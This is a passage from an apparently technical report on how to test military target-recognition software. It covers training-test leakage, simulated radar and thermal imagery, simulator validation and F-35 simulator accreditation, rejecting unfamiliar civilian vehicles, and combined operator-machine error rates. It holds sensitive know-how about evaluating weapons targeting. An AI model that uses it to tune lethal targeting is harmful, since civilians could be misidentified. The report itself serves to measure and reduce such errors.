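The extra training improved results on drone images but worsened them on ground-level ones. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter measure that averages over tighter overlap standards. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that developers still need military training images. They could not separate the effects of viewpoint and place, because all the drone images came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway. Differences in how boxes were drawn also lowered some scores. The annotators included a tank's gun barrel in the box and the detectors sometimes left it out, so a detector could lose credit for a tank it had found.

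Most of the detectors had trained on photographs without a class for tanks, so the researchers merged civilian and military vehicles into a single "vehicle" class and mapped the detectors' own classes onto it, including cars, boats, trains and aeroplanes. A detector that found a T-72 and called it a boat would get full credit. A correctly boxed civilian van would also count as a correct detection, so the scores don't measure how often the detectors mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. The researchers acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge the threat from each detected vehicle, and say they did not intend the models for operational use.

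### Keeping test images out of training

A network can score well on images that closely resemble its training images without being able to recognise anything new. Engineers call this leakage. If researchers put a random 80 percent of the frames from the US Army's infrared videos into the training set, 96 percent of the test frames would have at least one neighbouring frame there, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later.

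*YOLOatr* (2025) divides the same videos in two ways. In its "correlated" division, the training and test images come from the same distances. In its "decorrelated" division, the network trains on closer vehicles and is tested on more distant ones. The decorrelated test is fairer, but it still uses the same vehicles in the same desert. An official ATRNet-STAR test splits its images at random, so it too cannot reveal the collapse in new scenes that Shaya found. To measure performance on new vehicles in new places, testers have to put all images of any given vehicle, place or day in either the training set or the test set, not both.

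Even that may not be enough for large networks pretrained on pictures from the internet, because those pictures may include a public test set. A government can avoid this by collecting its own test images, keeping them secret and running developers' software on them itself.

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if developers can take the test repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a program, each with a true error rate of 2 percent, to a test with 1,000 vehicles. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured error rate will average about 1.2 percent, just by luck. The government can limit attempts or use new images for the final decision. It also needs a separate team to check the labels, since outsiders cannot find mistakes in a secret set. Avengers Labs could add such a test fairly easily, because companies already work inside the platform without downloading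 the footage, but someone would first have to label the civilian vehicles.

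## Synthetic images and simulation as evidence

A simulated image comes with a reliable label, because the programmer chose the vehicle in it. A simulator could also produce images of the civilian lorries, tractors and aid convoys missing from military image collections, from any angle and on any terrain.

Developers can train software on simulated images and then test it on real ones. If the simulator misrepresents the vehicles, the software will make mistakes on the real images and the testers will count them. Testers can also test the software on simulated images. If the simulator leaves out mud, software that fails on muddy trucks will pass, and the results will not show the problem. The risk is greater when one simulator produces both the training and the test images, because the software may have learned quirks found only in that simulator's images.

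### From a vehicle model to an image

*Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method for simulating radar images of a vehicle. An engineer builds a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle and estimates how strongly each surface reflects radio waves. If no drawings of a foreign vehicle are available, the engineer can work from photographs and video. A program then sends rays from points on an imaginary dome around the vehicle and follows them as they bounce between the hull, the turret and the ground. It adds up the returning echoes, some of which reinforce each other while others cancel. Finally, it applies the blur and noise of the radar it is simulating.

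Solving the equations for radio waves exactly would take too long for thousands of images, so fast simulators use approximations. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two French simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM searches the vehicle model for shapes that return strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners where two or three plates meet, and calculates each echo from a formula. Salsa follows rays through up to five bounces in this study, but it can miss small parts that fall between the rays. As used in the study, neither program calculated how waves bend around edges. Both calculated the scene once, from the middle of the aircraft's flight path, whereas a real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses sent along the path. The simulated images therefore lack gradual changes in shadow and some focusing faults.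 Simulated ground is usually simple too, such as grass or a uniform rough surface.

A thermal-camera simulator has to calculate temperature as well as shape. For each surface, it adds up the heat from sunlight, the air and the engine, subtracts the heat the surface loses, and calculates the temperature over the day. It then converts the temperature into infrared radiation, reduces the radiation to account for haze and moisture along the line of sight, and adds the camera's blur and noise.

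Small errors in the inputs can change the picture considerably. A surface's emissivity is the heat radiation it gives off as a share of the maximum possible at its temperature. If an engineer enters 0.95 for a panel at 27°C that faces a cold, clear sky, and the true value is 0.90, the panel will look roughly two or three degrees too warm. When a truck and the ground are almost the same temperature, that error could make a nearly invisible truck stand out. Testers must also enter how long the engine has been running and whether the truck stood in the shade that morning, and for a combat scene they would have to guess both.

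### SAMPLE and its matched pairs

In 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), a dataset for comparing real and simulated radar images. It pairs each real image with a simulated one of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, count 1,345 pairs, with 806 for training and 539 for testing. The ten vehicle types are three tanks (M1, M60 and T-72), two infantry fighting vehicles (BMP-2 and M2), an armoured carrier, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, an army truck and a tracked cargo carrier. All are military, so researchers can't use SAMPLE to measure how often software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, though they also use it to test whether software can flag unfamiliar types.

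The laboratory carefully modelled the actual vehicles in the real images, setting their moving parts and equipment from notes and photographs of the original measurements. The simulated background is much simpler. Kim and colleagues point out that the ground is a uniform rough surface that differs noticeably from real ground in brightness and graininess. If an army combined real images of tanks with simulated images of civilian lorries, a network could learn to tell the two apart by the ground.

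Camus and colleagues object that the pairs match too closely. The laboratory shifted each real image until the vehicle was exactly where it was in the simulated partner. Software in service could not do this, because choosing the right partner requires knowing the vehicle's type, which the software is meant to identify. SAMPLE also covers only viewing angles from 10 to 80 degrees around the vehicle, about a fifth of the full circle. This leaves out views from directly in front, behind or to the side, which may be the hardest. Close matching makes sense for studying how simulated echoes differ from real ones, since the vehicle should be the same in both, but it makes SAMPLE a poor guide to how well software trained on simulated images will recognise vehicles that nobody has measured.

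### Trained on simulated images, tested on real ones

Camus and colleagues measured how much the matching helped by repeating experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues, in which the best method for training a single network on SAMPLE's simulated images had identified 91 percent of the real ones. When Camus's team returned the real images to their original positions and added other variants of the T-72 and BMP-2, the same method scored 48 percent. This result does not separate the effects of the two changes. But when the team also shifted the training images at random, the highest score from any method rose from 49 to 66 percent, which suggests that position accounted for part of the loss.

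The team then simulated its own training images with vehicle models from the internet. These models had errors that an army might easily make when modelling an enemy vehicle. The bulldozer was 30 centimetres too long, the T-72 had no fuel barrel, and the team had modelled a log on the back of the anti-aircraft gun as metal. The method that had scored 91 percent now scored 20 percent on real MSTAR images, where guessing would score 10 percent. Training had appeared to go well, so developers without real images would have had no warning of the failure.

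The team varied whatever it could not know, a technique called domain randomisation. Each time the network trained on an image, a program changed the radar's resolution and noise, the ground's brightness and the vehicle's position, and deleted half of the brightest points on the vehicle. The team also used adversarial training, which adds small changes designed to mislead the network. These two techniques and a larger network raised accuracy to 75 percent, and later work raised it further.

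| Simulated training images | Real test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, earlier method | SAMPLE, aligned | 91% |
| SAMPLE, earlier method | SAMPLE, not aligned, with added variants | 48% |
| MOCEM, earlier method | MSTAR | 20% |
| MOCEM, domain randomisation, 2022 | MSTAR | 75% |
| MOCEM, 2025 | MSTAR | 81% |
| Salsa, 2025 | MSTAR | 86% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together, 2025 | MSTAR | 88% |
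| Salsa with varied ground, 2026 | MSTAR | 87% |

The 2025 results for the two simulators come from the same vehicle models, materials and training method, so the simulators account for the gap of almost 6 points. Camus and colleagues stress that the two programs share most of their physics, but the choice between them had a larger effect than many improvements to recognition software.

With both simulators combined, the network labelled 20 percent of the images of the T-72 tank as another tank, the T-62. It recognised 99 percent of the bulldozer images, but they all show the same bulldozer, so they are weak evidence about civilian vehicles in general.

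Training on real images also has limits. In the 2022 study, a network trained on real images of one T-72 variant recognised 93 percent of new images of that variant but only 72 percent of images of other variants. The network trained entirely on simulated images recognised 77 percent of T-72s across all variants. The comparison is somewhat biased towards simulation, because the simulation-trained network also used a more elaborate training method.

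Some researchers use a generative network to make simulated images look more real. Camus and colleagues report scores of almost 95 percent with this approach. But the network needs real images to learn from, and an earlier study by Camus's group found that it could not improve images of vehicle types it had not trained on. It would therefore be least useful for civilian vehicles that nobody has measured.

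### A simulated test that was too easy

The newest Salsa study, from August 2026, shows how far a simulated test can differ from a real one. Camus and colleagues generated 21,600 training images in under ten minutes on one graphics card, while the 2022 set had taken two weeks on two ordinary computers. This speed let them simulate the same vehicles on different kinds of ground and measure the effect of echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground. Networks trained without those echoes scored 78 percent on the real MSTAR images, and networks trained with perfectly flat ground scored 79 percent. Training with each of nine kinds of rough ground separately gave scores from 82 to 86 percent, and training with all nine together gave 87 percent.

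The team also took the networks trained on all nine and tested them on simulated images with the same viewing angles as the MSTAR images. They averaged 93.6 percent accuracy, an error rate of about 6 percent, compared with about 13 percent on real images. The researchers had added misleading noise to the simulated test images to represent the gap between simulation and reality, but not enough to close it. They were comparing types of ground and did not offer the figure as an estimate of real performance.

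A simulator that gets overall performance wrong might still predict the effect of a change. In the simulated tests, training on the wrong kind of ground lowered performance by 3.7 points on average. On the real images, training on the best of the nine grounds beat the average of the other eight by 1.7 points. If the best one resembled the real ground most closely, the simulation got the direction of the effect right but made it about twice as large. The researchers believe the vehicles in MSTAR all stood on the same field, so only the simulated tests support the claim that training on all nine grounds makes the software reliable on different ground.

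### What validation would require

A simulator can match the real average misidentification rate even when it is wrong about nearly every failure. Suppose testers take real images of 100 civilian vehicles of each of four types, then simulate the same 400 vehicles in the same conditions.

| Type of vehicle | Nominated in simulation | Nominated in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Vans | 2 | 2 |
| Buses | 4 | 4 |
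| Tractors | 30 | 4 |
| Flatbed lorries | 4 | 30 |
| All 400 | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) |

A tester who compared only the bottom row would think the simulator was perfect. The developer would then spend months improving the software's performance on tractors, and a commander might approve the software for a district where 70 percent of the traffic is flatbed lorries. If the other three types made up 10 percent each, the simulation would predict a false-positive rate of 6.4 percent there, but the real rate would be 22 percent.

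Testers therefore need to compare simulated and real failures for each type of object and each operating condition. They also need cases that the simulator's builders did not use to adjust it, since builders can change the ground or the materials until the averages agree. Camus's group has used MSTAR scores to compare settings since 2022, so MSTAR is no longer a fully independent check on its work. The 2025 study by Camus and colleagues mentions a better check, in which the team trained software for a different radar and different vehicles without seeing the real test images. The team says the results were similar but gives no figures. This supports using simulation for training, but it does not show that a simulator can predict which vehicles the software will misidentify.

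A simulator that can do so would save many real trials. Testers could simulate thousands of vehicles, take real images of 400 of them, and correct the simulated error rate by the average difference between the simulated and real results for those 400. If that difference is small, the standard error of the correction (the typical size of its chance error) is about √(D/n), where n is the number of pairs and D is the share of pairs in which the two results disagree. With 400 real vehicles alone and an error rate of 10 percent, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the results disagree for only four vehicles, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, which would take 3,600 real vehicles without the simulator. With the simulator in the table, the results disagree for at least 52 vehicles, so the standard error is at least 1.8 points. That is larger than with the 400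 real vehicles alone, so the testers would do better to ignore the simulation.

Even with a good simulator, confirming the very low error rate needed in the example town would take tens of thousands of real vehicles. Simulation is more useful for finding conditions that cause many errors, so that testers can recreate those conditions on a range. Staged near-accidents serve a similar purpose in testing driverless cars.

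### The F-35 simulator

The American military has taken simulated operational testing furthest in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), which it built to finish testing the F-35 fighter. Pilots at a naval air station in Maryland sit in cockpit simulators under domed displays and fly missions against simulated aircraft and missile batteries. The simulator runs the F-35's mission software, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The JSE tests a whole aircraft and its pilots, so it doesn't measure how often civilian objects are mistaken for targets, but it shows how much work a credible simulation can take.

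Live flights could not replace the simulation. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 64 simulated trials: 11 defences against enemy aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 combined attacks. These trials required dense defences with the latest enemy systems, which open-air ranges do not have. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* adds that using some of the F-35's functions on a range could reveal secrets to adversaries. The test team still flew everything it could, including weapon releases and missions against emulated enemy radars, and finished those flights in June 2021.

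The Pentagon expected the simulator to be ready in 2017, but DOT&E found that the date slipped by almost a year every year. GAO reported that in August 2020 programme officials decided the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and needed fixing before any further testing. By April 2022 they had identified 32 faults to fix, and six remained in February 2023. One example from GAO is a display that lost track of certain surface-to-air missiles, which could have made the aircraft look worse than it was.

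The test team completed the last trial on 21 September 2023, when the manufacturer had built more than 900 aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Because the trials finished so late, any fault they revealed would be more expensive to fix on finished aircraft. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. *Lockheed Martin awarded contract for F-35 simulation software* (Carlson, 2017) reports a $50.8 million contract change for simulation software, which covered only part of the work.

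DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* concludes that the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) made adequate testing of the F-35 possible, though DOT&E had itself championed the simulator. The evidence that the JSE is accurate is strongest for its model of the aircraft, because testers could compare that model with data from real flights. They could not check the models of enemy systems this way when no test range had the real system, so those models presumably depend on intelligence.

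Other F-35 simulations were less successful. The programme planned to reduce flight tests of later software by relying on Lockheed Martin's laboratories, but the plan failed. DOT&E found that the laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets.

### Accreditation for a stated use

The Pentagon requires three steps before using a simulation as official test evidence. In verification, engineers check that the program does what its designers intended. In validation, they check that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. In accreditation, an official or committee accepts it for a particular use. DOT&E wants live data to support all three steps.

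For the JSE, engineers compared individual components and the whole simulated aircraft with flight-test data. An executive committee for the F-35 test accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023. AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre, credits a "non-traditional" approach with speeding up the process, in which the operational testers joined the validation team and took over management of the simulator. They brought experience of flight testing, but they also needed an accredited simulator to finish their own test, which is a reason to include outside reviewers as well.

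Accrediting a simulation for one use does not accredit it for others. *U.S. Navy uses Joint Simulation Environment* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Navy has used the JSE to develop tactics for F-35s flying with uncrewed combat aircraft, and plans to add three more types of aircraft to it. Flight data from the F-35 cannot validate the models of those aircraft.

The stated use for a target-recognition simulator might be to predict, within two percentage points, how often version 3 of the software nominates six types of civilian lorry as targets. The statement would also specify the thermal camera, a range of one to three kilometres, and dry weather. Officials would need to validate the simulator again for snow or for a seventh type of lorry. They would also need to do so after the developer retrained the software, because the new version might rely on details that the simulator leaves out.

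## Civilian objects the system has never seen

A list of six civilian lorries leaves out most wartime road traffic. A drone over farmland may film a combine harvester, a water tanker or a delivery van that villagers have turned into an ambulance. As the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, an ordinary classifier must assign each of these to one of its existing classes, even if its training data contained nothing similar.

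### Why every object gets a label

The last layer of a typical neural network produces a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a network has three classes, and a harvester scores 5 for military truck, 3 for tank and 1 for car. The share for military truck is e^5/(e^5 + e^3 + e^1), so the operator sees "military truck, 0.87". This means only that the harvester fits that class better than the other two, because the three shares add up to 1 and leave none for "something else".

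The mistake matters when the class that fits best is a military one. Labelling the water tanker a civilian lorry is slightly wrong but harmless, whereas labelling it an army fuel tanker misidentifies a civilian vehicle as a military one. A harvester has a hot engine, a boxy body and a long unloading pipe that could look like a gun barrel from some angles. The ambulance is a different problem because it still looks like a van, so software that detects unfamiliar shapes will not flag it.

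Shaya's radar network mistook vehicles for other models more often as the gap between the training and test angles grew, from 26 percent of images at 15 degrees to 90 percent at 45. Those were vehicles it had trained on from other angles. If a type is missing from the training data, a classifier that cannot reject objects will misidentify it every time.

### Open-set recognition

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. In open-set recognition, the test includes whole classes that are absent from the training data, as well as new examples of familiar ones. The software must be able to answer "unknown". They measure how open a problem is with the formula

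openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + classes to identify)).

If a system trains on ten types of object, has to identify all ten and meets only those ten, openness is zero. In a town with 200 types, including the original ten, openness is 1 − √(20/210), or about 69 percent. The formula uses only the number of types and ignores their appearance, so adding 190 kinds of lorry would give the same result as adding 190 kinds of garden shed.

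The definition also includes a measure of how far a classifier extends its labels beyond its evidence. If software measures only an object's length and engine temperature, a simple classifier draws a line on a graph of the two, with tanks on one side and cars on the other. Everything on the tank side counts as a tank, however far it lies from any tank in the training data. Scheirer and colleagues define open space risk as the share of the region labelled "tank" that lies far from known tanks. They look for the classifier that minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of its errors on the training data. Their own method adds a second line on the far side of the tanks, so that only objects between the two lines count as tanks, though a harvester may still fall between them.

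Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where the object belongs to a class the system was not trained on, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the image is unusual. A harvester can be an example of the first, and a T-72 under fresh snow an example of the second. Ideally, the software would reject the harvester and still recognise the tank. A check for blurred or dark images would not reject a clear image of the harvester, and a check that rejects anything unusual might also reject the tank.

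### Four ways to reject an object

The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold. The software labels an object "unknown" whenever its highest score is below the threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar objects, such as 95 percent, passes. Raw scores can work better than softmax shares, because the shares depend only on the differences between scores. A real military truck with scores of 12, 10 and 8 would get the same 0.87 as the harvester with 5, 3 and 1. A threshold of 8 on the highest raw score would accept the truck and reject the harvester.

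This fails if the harvester also gets a high raw score. Boult and colleagues point out in *Learning and the Unknown* that unknown objects do not always produce uncertain results. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) found that threshold methods widely accept unknown objects that resemble familiar classes, and that more powerful networks can make the problem worse. Their alternative checks whether there is enough evidence for the class the software has chosen. It substantially reduced confident mistakes on birds, aircraft and a difficult set of everyday photographs, but they did not test it on military vehicles.

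A second method measures distance from the training examples. The software passes a set of reference images through the network and records the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each one. It scales every list to the same overall length, finds the distance from each to its nearest neighbour, and sets a cut-off that only 1 percent of these distances exceed. It then rejects any new image whose nearest neighbour is farther away than the cut-off. Bendale (2016) introduced a related method, OpenMax, which uses activity in the network's second-to-last layer to estimate the probability that an object belongs to an unknown class. Both methods can miss unfamiliar objects because they rely on numbers the network learned for separating the familiar classes, which may omit the details that distinguish a harvester from a truck.

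Developers can also add a reject class and fill it with images of buses, sheds, cattle and anything else they can photograph. This helps with objects similar to those in the images. But Scheirer and colleagues warn that even a very large sample of non-targets biases the software towards the kinds collected, and Boult and colleagues consider a reject class insufficient for handling unknown objects. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a way to reject unknown objects without collecting examples of them. For each vehicle type, the network learns a point that represents everything else, and training pushes images of that type away from it. The software rejects a new image if it lies too close to the point for its best-matching type.

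A fourth approach is to use vision-language models, which compare pictures with written names. They are trained on huge collections of pictures and text, so they may recognise a combine harvester even if the army never collected an image of one. But somebody still has to write the list of names. A detector whose list includes "truck" and "tank" but not "harvester" has the same problem as an ordinary classifier, although it may have a threshold below which it reports nothing.

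### Results on radar and overhead images

The 2024 radar study used seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types for training and held out the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. With "unknown" counted as the correct answer for those three, overall accuracy was 73.7 percent for OpenMax, 86.7 percent for a threshold on the highest raw score and 89.0 percent for the study's own method.

High overall accuracy can hide many failures to reject unfamiliar vehicles. Of the 2,425 test images, 587 showed the three held-out types, so a classifier that named every familiar vehicle correctly and never rejected anything would still be right 76 percent of the time, more often than OpenMax. If accuracy means the share of correct answers, 89.0 percent accuracy amounts to about 267 errors. The study doesn't report how many of these errors were held-out vehicles labelled as familiar ones, but if all of them were, the software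 failed to reject 45 percent of the held-out vehicles.

The errors also don't show how the method would treat civilian objects. All three held-out types are military, and two are closely related to familiar types, the T-62 and the BTR-60. A system that labels a T-72 as a T-62 has failed at open-set recognition, but it hasn't misidentified a civilian object.

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors that search for whatever objects the user names. The test set had 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The best detector, OWLv2, found 25 percent of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were wrong. Tsourveloudis calls the 69 percent a false positive rate, but it is a share of detections, so precision was 31 percent.

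Long lists of names caused much of the trouble for another detector, Grounding DINO. With all 80 names, it found 218 objects. When Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of things present in each picture, about three on average, it found 2,650. An army could not do this because it would not know in advance what is in the picture. Adding "Aerial view of" to each of those names raised precision to 93 percent, but the detector then found only 2 percent of the objects.

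The detectors were trained mostly on ground-level pictures, and Tsourveloudis deliberately gave them no extra training, so a version adapted to aerial images would probably do better. Some categories also overlapped, such as "vehicle" and "pickup truck", which made the test harder. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that its vision-language method, adapted to overhead images with a few labelled examples, beat existing methods at detecting unfamiliar content. It also reports that existing benchmarks suit such images poorly. Alblas and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as a classifier on videos from Ukraine, and they note that such models have been trained on relatively few defence images.

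### Fifty copies of one network

An army might hope to use an outlier check as a general warning, sending flagged images to an analyst and trusting the rest. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested this idea in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They added heavy random noise to the simulated half of SAMPLE, the collection of paired real and simulated radar images, and trained 50 copies of a network on it. The copies differed only in their random starting values. The outlier check was the nearest-neighbour method, with a cut-off meant to flag 1 percent of images like those in training.

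The team examined four copies in detail. The copies flagged 48 to 92 percent of the simulated images without the added noise, although they classified 91 to 99 percent of all such images correctly. The copy that flagged the most was right more often on flagged images (92 percent) than on unflagged ones (83 percent). The table gives the results for 1,345 real images, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

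| Copy | Images flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among unflagged | Share of all wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 48% | 24% | 47% |
| B | 30% | 31% | 15% | 47% |
| C | 16% | 28% | 17% | 23% |
| D | 32% | 22% | 8% | 56% |

Flagged answers were about 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones. But most flagged answers were still correct for three of the copies, and about half were correct for the fourth. An analyst who checked only flagged images from copy C would miss 77 percent of its errors.

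Across all 50 copies, those that flagged fewer of the real images tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.36. The correlation was not statistically significant for the other sets of radar images. Copy D flagged 96 percent of 114 real images taken from a much steeper angle, the largest share of the four copies, but was also the most accurate on them, at 81 percent. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the check is not a good substitute for measuring accuracy.

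The check flagged all 7,200 photographs of household objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. A supplier could truthfully advertise this as a 100 percent detection rate for outliers, but nobody needs a weapon to tell a tank from a household object. The study included no unfamiliar vehicles, so it can't show whether the check would catch a harvester. It does show that retraining the same network can change which images it rejects, so testers need to repeat any test of rejection on the exact version the army will use.

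### How to test with held-out classes

A sound test keeps whole classes of object out of both the training data and the images that developers use to set thresholds. A test on harvesters, for example, requires that no photograph of a harvester appear in either set. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), each trial picks seven MSTAR types at random as familiar and treats the other three as unknown, so researchers cannot choose three convenient ones. But each trial needs a different network, and Rainey's results suggest that the average across trials may not describe the network in the weapon. To test the final version, testers need objects that the developer has never had.

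The objects held out of training should be civilian and resemble targets. A team independent of the developer should pick them after studying the places where the army expects to use the system. The team might choose harvesters, mobile cranes and lorries carrying pipes, and it should keep the list secret until the developer has frozen the software. If the system uses a large pretrained network, that network's training data probably included pictures of harvesters. This may help the system in service, but the test then no longer measures how it responds to a kind of object it has never seen.

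Scoring also needs care. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the usual outlier scores cannot show whether a detector has ignored an unknown object altogether. It recommends measures that include a count of unknown objects that the detector located but gave a familiar class. For a weapon, the count should be narrower. Ignoring a harvester, rejecting it as unknown or calling it a bus are all acceptable, and only a target label is a misidentification. The results of an imaginary test, with 100 different vehicles of each held-out type, might look like this:

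| Held-out type | Nominated as targets |
|---|---|
| Combine harvester | 40 of 100 |
| Water tanker | 35 of 100 |
| Mobile crane | 24 of 100 |
| School bus | 1 of 100 |

The average is 25 percent, but it depends on which types the team chose. Adding 100 examples each of ten objects that look nothing like a target would reduce it to 7 percent if the system made no errors on them, without making harvesters safer. Testers therefore need to report a rate for each type, as with familiar vehicles, and the detection rate for real targets at the same threshold. Those targets should include tanks with improvised armour, because a threshold strict enough to reject most harvesters may also reject those tanks.

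The developer can then solve much of that particular problem by adding harvesters to the training data, but the next test will need a new set of unfamiliar objects.

### How many unfamiliar objects to expect

The test measures how the system responds to unfamiliar objects, but not how often it will encounter them. An army can estimate that frequency with the Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If observers record 2,000 objects in a district, and 60 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next object will be of an unrecorded type is about 60/2,000, or 3 percent.

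The estimate comes from treating each object on the list in turn as the next to arrive and checking whether its type appears among the other 1,999. The type is missing only when the object is the sole example of it, which is true of 60 of the 2,000 objects. The estimate has sampling error. If another 30 types appeared exactly twice, for example, the 95 percent interval would run from about 2 to 4 percent.

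Suppose the developer adds every observed type to the training data, and the software still nominates 30 percent of objects of unseen types. In the example town with 5 targets and 2,000 civilian vehicles, about 60 vehicles would be of unseen types, and the software would falsely nominate 18 of them. It would also falsely nominate about 19 of the other 1,940, at the usual rate of 1 percent. Precision would fall from 19 to about 11 percent.

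The estimate of how often the system will meet a new type of object depends on how finely the observers divide objects into types. If they record every heavy vehicle as "lorry", they will see few types only once and the estimate will be close to zero, even if the software reacts very differently to a lorry with a crane. The observations must also be a fair sample. A sample of two thousand vehicles from one morning on one road could miss those that travel only at night or on market days.

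### New districts and geographic limits

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next object comes from the same mixture as the first 2,000, which is not true in another district. A survey of a farming area does not cover the container lifters and fuel barges in a port, so the 3 percent estimate does not account for them. If 15 percent of objects in the port belong to types missing from the original list, the army will meet five times as many unfamiliar objects as it expected. It needs a new survey there. The farming area may also need a new survey when the harvest begins or people start to flee, because both change what is on the roads.

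A commander can limit the system to an area that observers have surveyed recently, which keeps the estimate relevant. Choosing an area with little traffic also reduces the number of errors. If 3 percent of civilian vehicles are of unseen types, the system would meet an average of 0.6 such vehicles in an area with 20 civilian vehicles, compared with 60 in an area with 2,000.

However, a geographic limit does not keep civilian objects out of the area. A harvester can drive in, and an aid agency may send a type of vehicle that nobody there has used before. If jamming disrupts satellite navigation, the weapon may cross the boundary. The limit also leaves the software unchanged, so it would still misidentify a harvester inside the area 40 percent of the time, as in the imaginary test. Nor does the limit help with the improvised ambulance, because villagers can convert a van anywhere and the software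 will still classify it as a van.

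## Errors of the operator and the machine together

The software will classify the improvised ambulance as an ordinary van, but a person watching the drone's video might see villagers loading stretchers into it. Many armies rely on an operator like this to catch the software's mistakes. Testing the software and the operator separately cannot show what share of the approved strikes will be wrong.

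### Approved strikes in the example town

In the town with 5 targets and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the software produces an average of 4.75 true nominations and 20 false ones. If an operator approves 98 percent of the true nominations and rejects 80 percent of the false ones, the operator approves about 4.7 true and 4 false nominations, so 46 percent of approved strikes are wrong. If the operator rejects only 30 percent of the false nominations, the operator approves 14 of them, and 75 percent of approved strikes are wrong.

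In general, let T and F be the numbers of true and false nominations, and let h and a be the shares of each that the operator approves. Then

odds that an approved strike is wrong = (F/T) × (a/h).

Without an operator, the odds that a strike in the town is wrong are 20 to 4.75, or about 4.2 to 1. The first operator approves 20 percent of false nominations and 98 percent of true ones, which multiplies those odds by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. An operator who approves true and false nominations equally often leaves the odds unchanged, even if the check takes ten minutes. An operator who still approved 98 percent of true nominations would have to reject almost 99 percent of false ones to bring the share of wrong strikes down to 5 percent.

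An operator may approve few false nominations because of good judgement or just because of caution. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) uses signal detection theory to separate the two. The theory assumes that each object makes an impression on the observer, who reports a target if the strength of the impression exceeds a threshold. Skill, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. If both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, d′ = z(h) − z(a), where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the first operator this is 2.05 + 0.84, or about 2.9.

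| Operator | True nominations approved | False nominations approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Rejects 30% of false nominations | 98% | 70% | 75% |
| Rejects 80% of false nominations | 98% | 20% | 46% |
| Same skill as the row above, more cautious | 89% | 5% | 19% |

The last two operators are equally good at telling targets from civilian vehicles. In Turner's example, a pilot with unlimited munitions and orders to fire on anything that remotely resembles a target would set a very low threshold. The same pilot with a few missiles and orders to be certain would set a high one. The result of a joint test therefore holds only for the orders the operators had during the test.

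### Mistakes that come from the same picture

Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's error rate on ordinary traffic can understate how often the two together approve a civilian vehicle as a target, because the operator sees only the vehicles the software has flagged. Suppose the software mistakes 1 percent of the town's civilian vehicles, or 20 of them, for military ones, and the operator mistakes 5 percent of randomly chosen civilian vehicles. Multiplying the rates gives 0.05 percent, or one wrongly approved vehicle. But the 20 flagged vehicles are the ones that look most like targets, often because of a tarpaulin, a long pipe or poor light that would mislead a person too. The operator could easily be wrong about 20 percent of them, or 70 percent.

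Better software may not reduce wrong strikes if it removes only the mistakes that people already catch. Suppose 12 of the 20 false nominations are obvious, such as buses, and the operator rejects them all. The other eight are lorries carrying pipes, which look like rocket launchers in the thermal image, and the operator approves half of them. If the developer eliminates the 12 obvious errors, the software's precision rises from 19 to 37 percent, but the operator still approves four wrong strikes. The share of false nominations that the operator rejects also falls from 80 to 50 percent, although the operator is no worse at spotting them.

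An operator, like a second sensor, helps most by using information that the software did not have, such as another camera angle, a report from a colleague on the ground or a list of the water company's lorries.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. It can lead them to act on wrong advice, or to overlook something because the machine did not report it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer. Students using the computer noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 percent of those events. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

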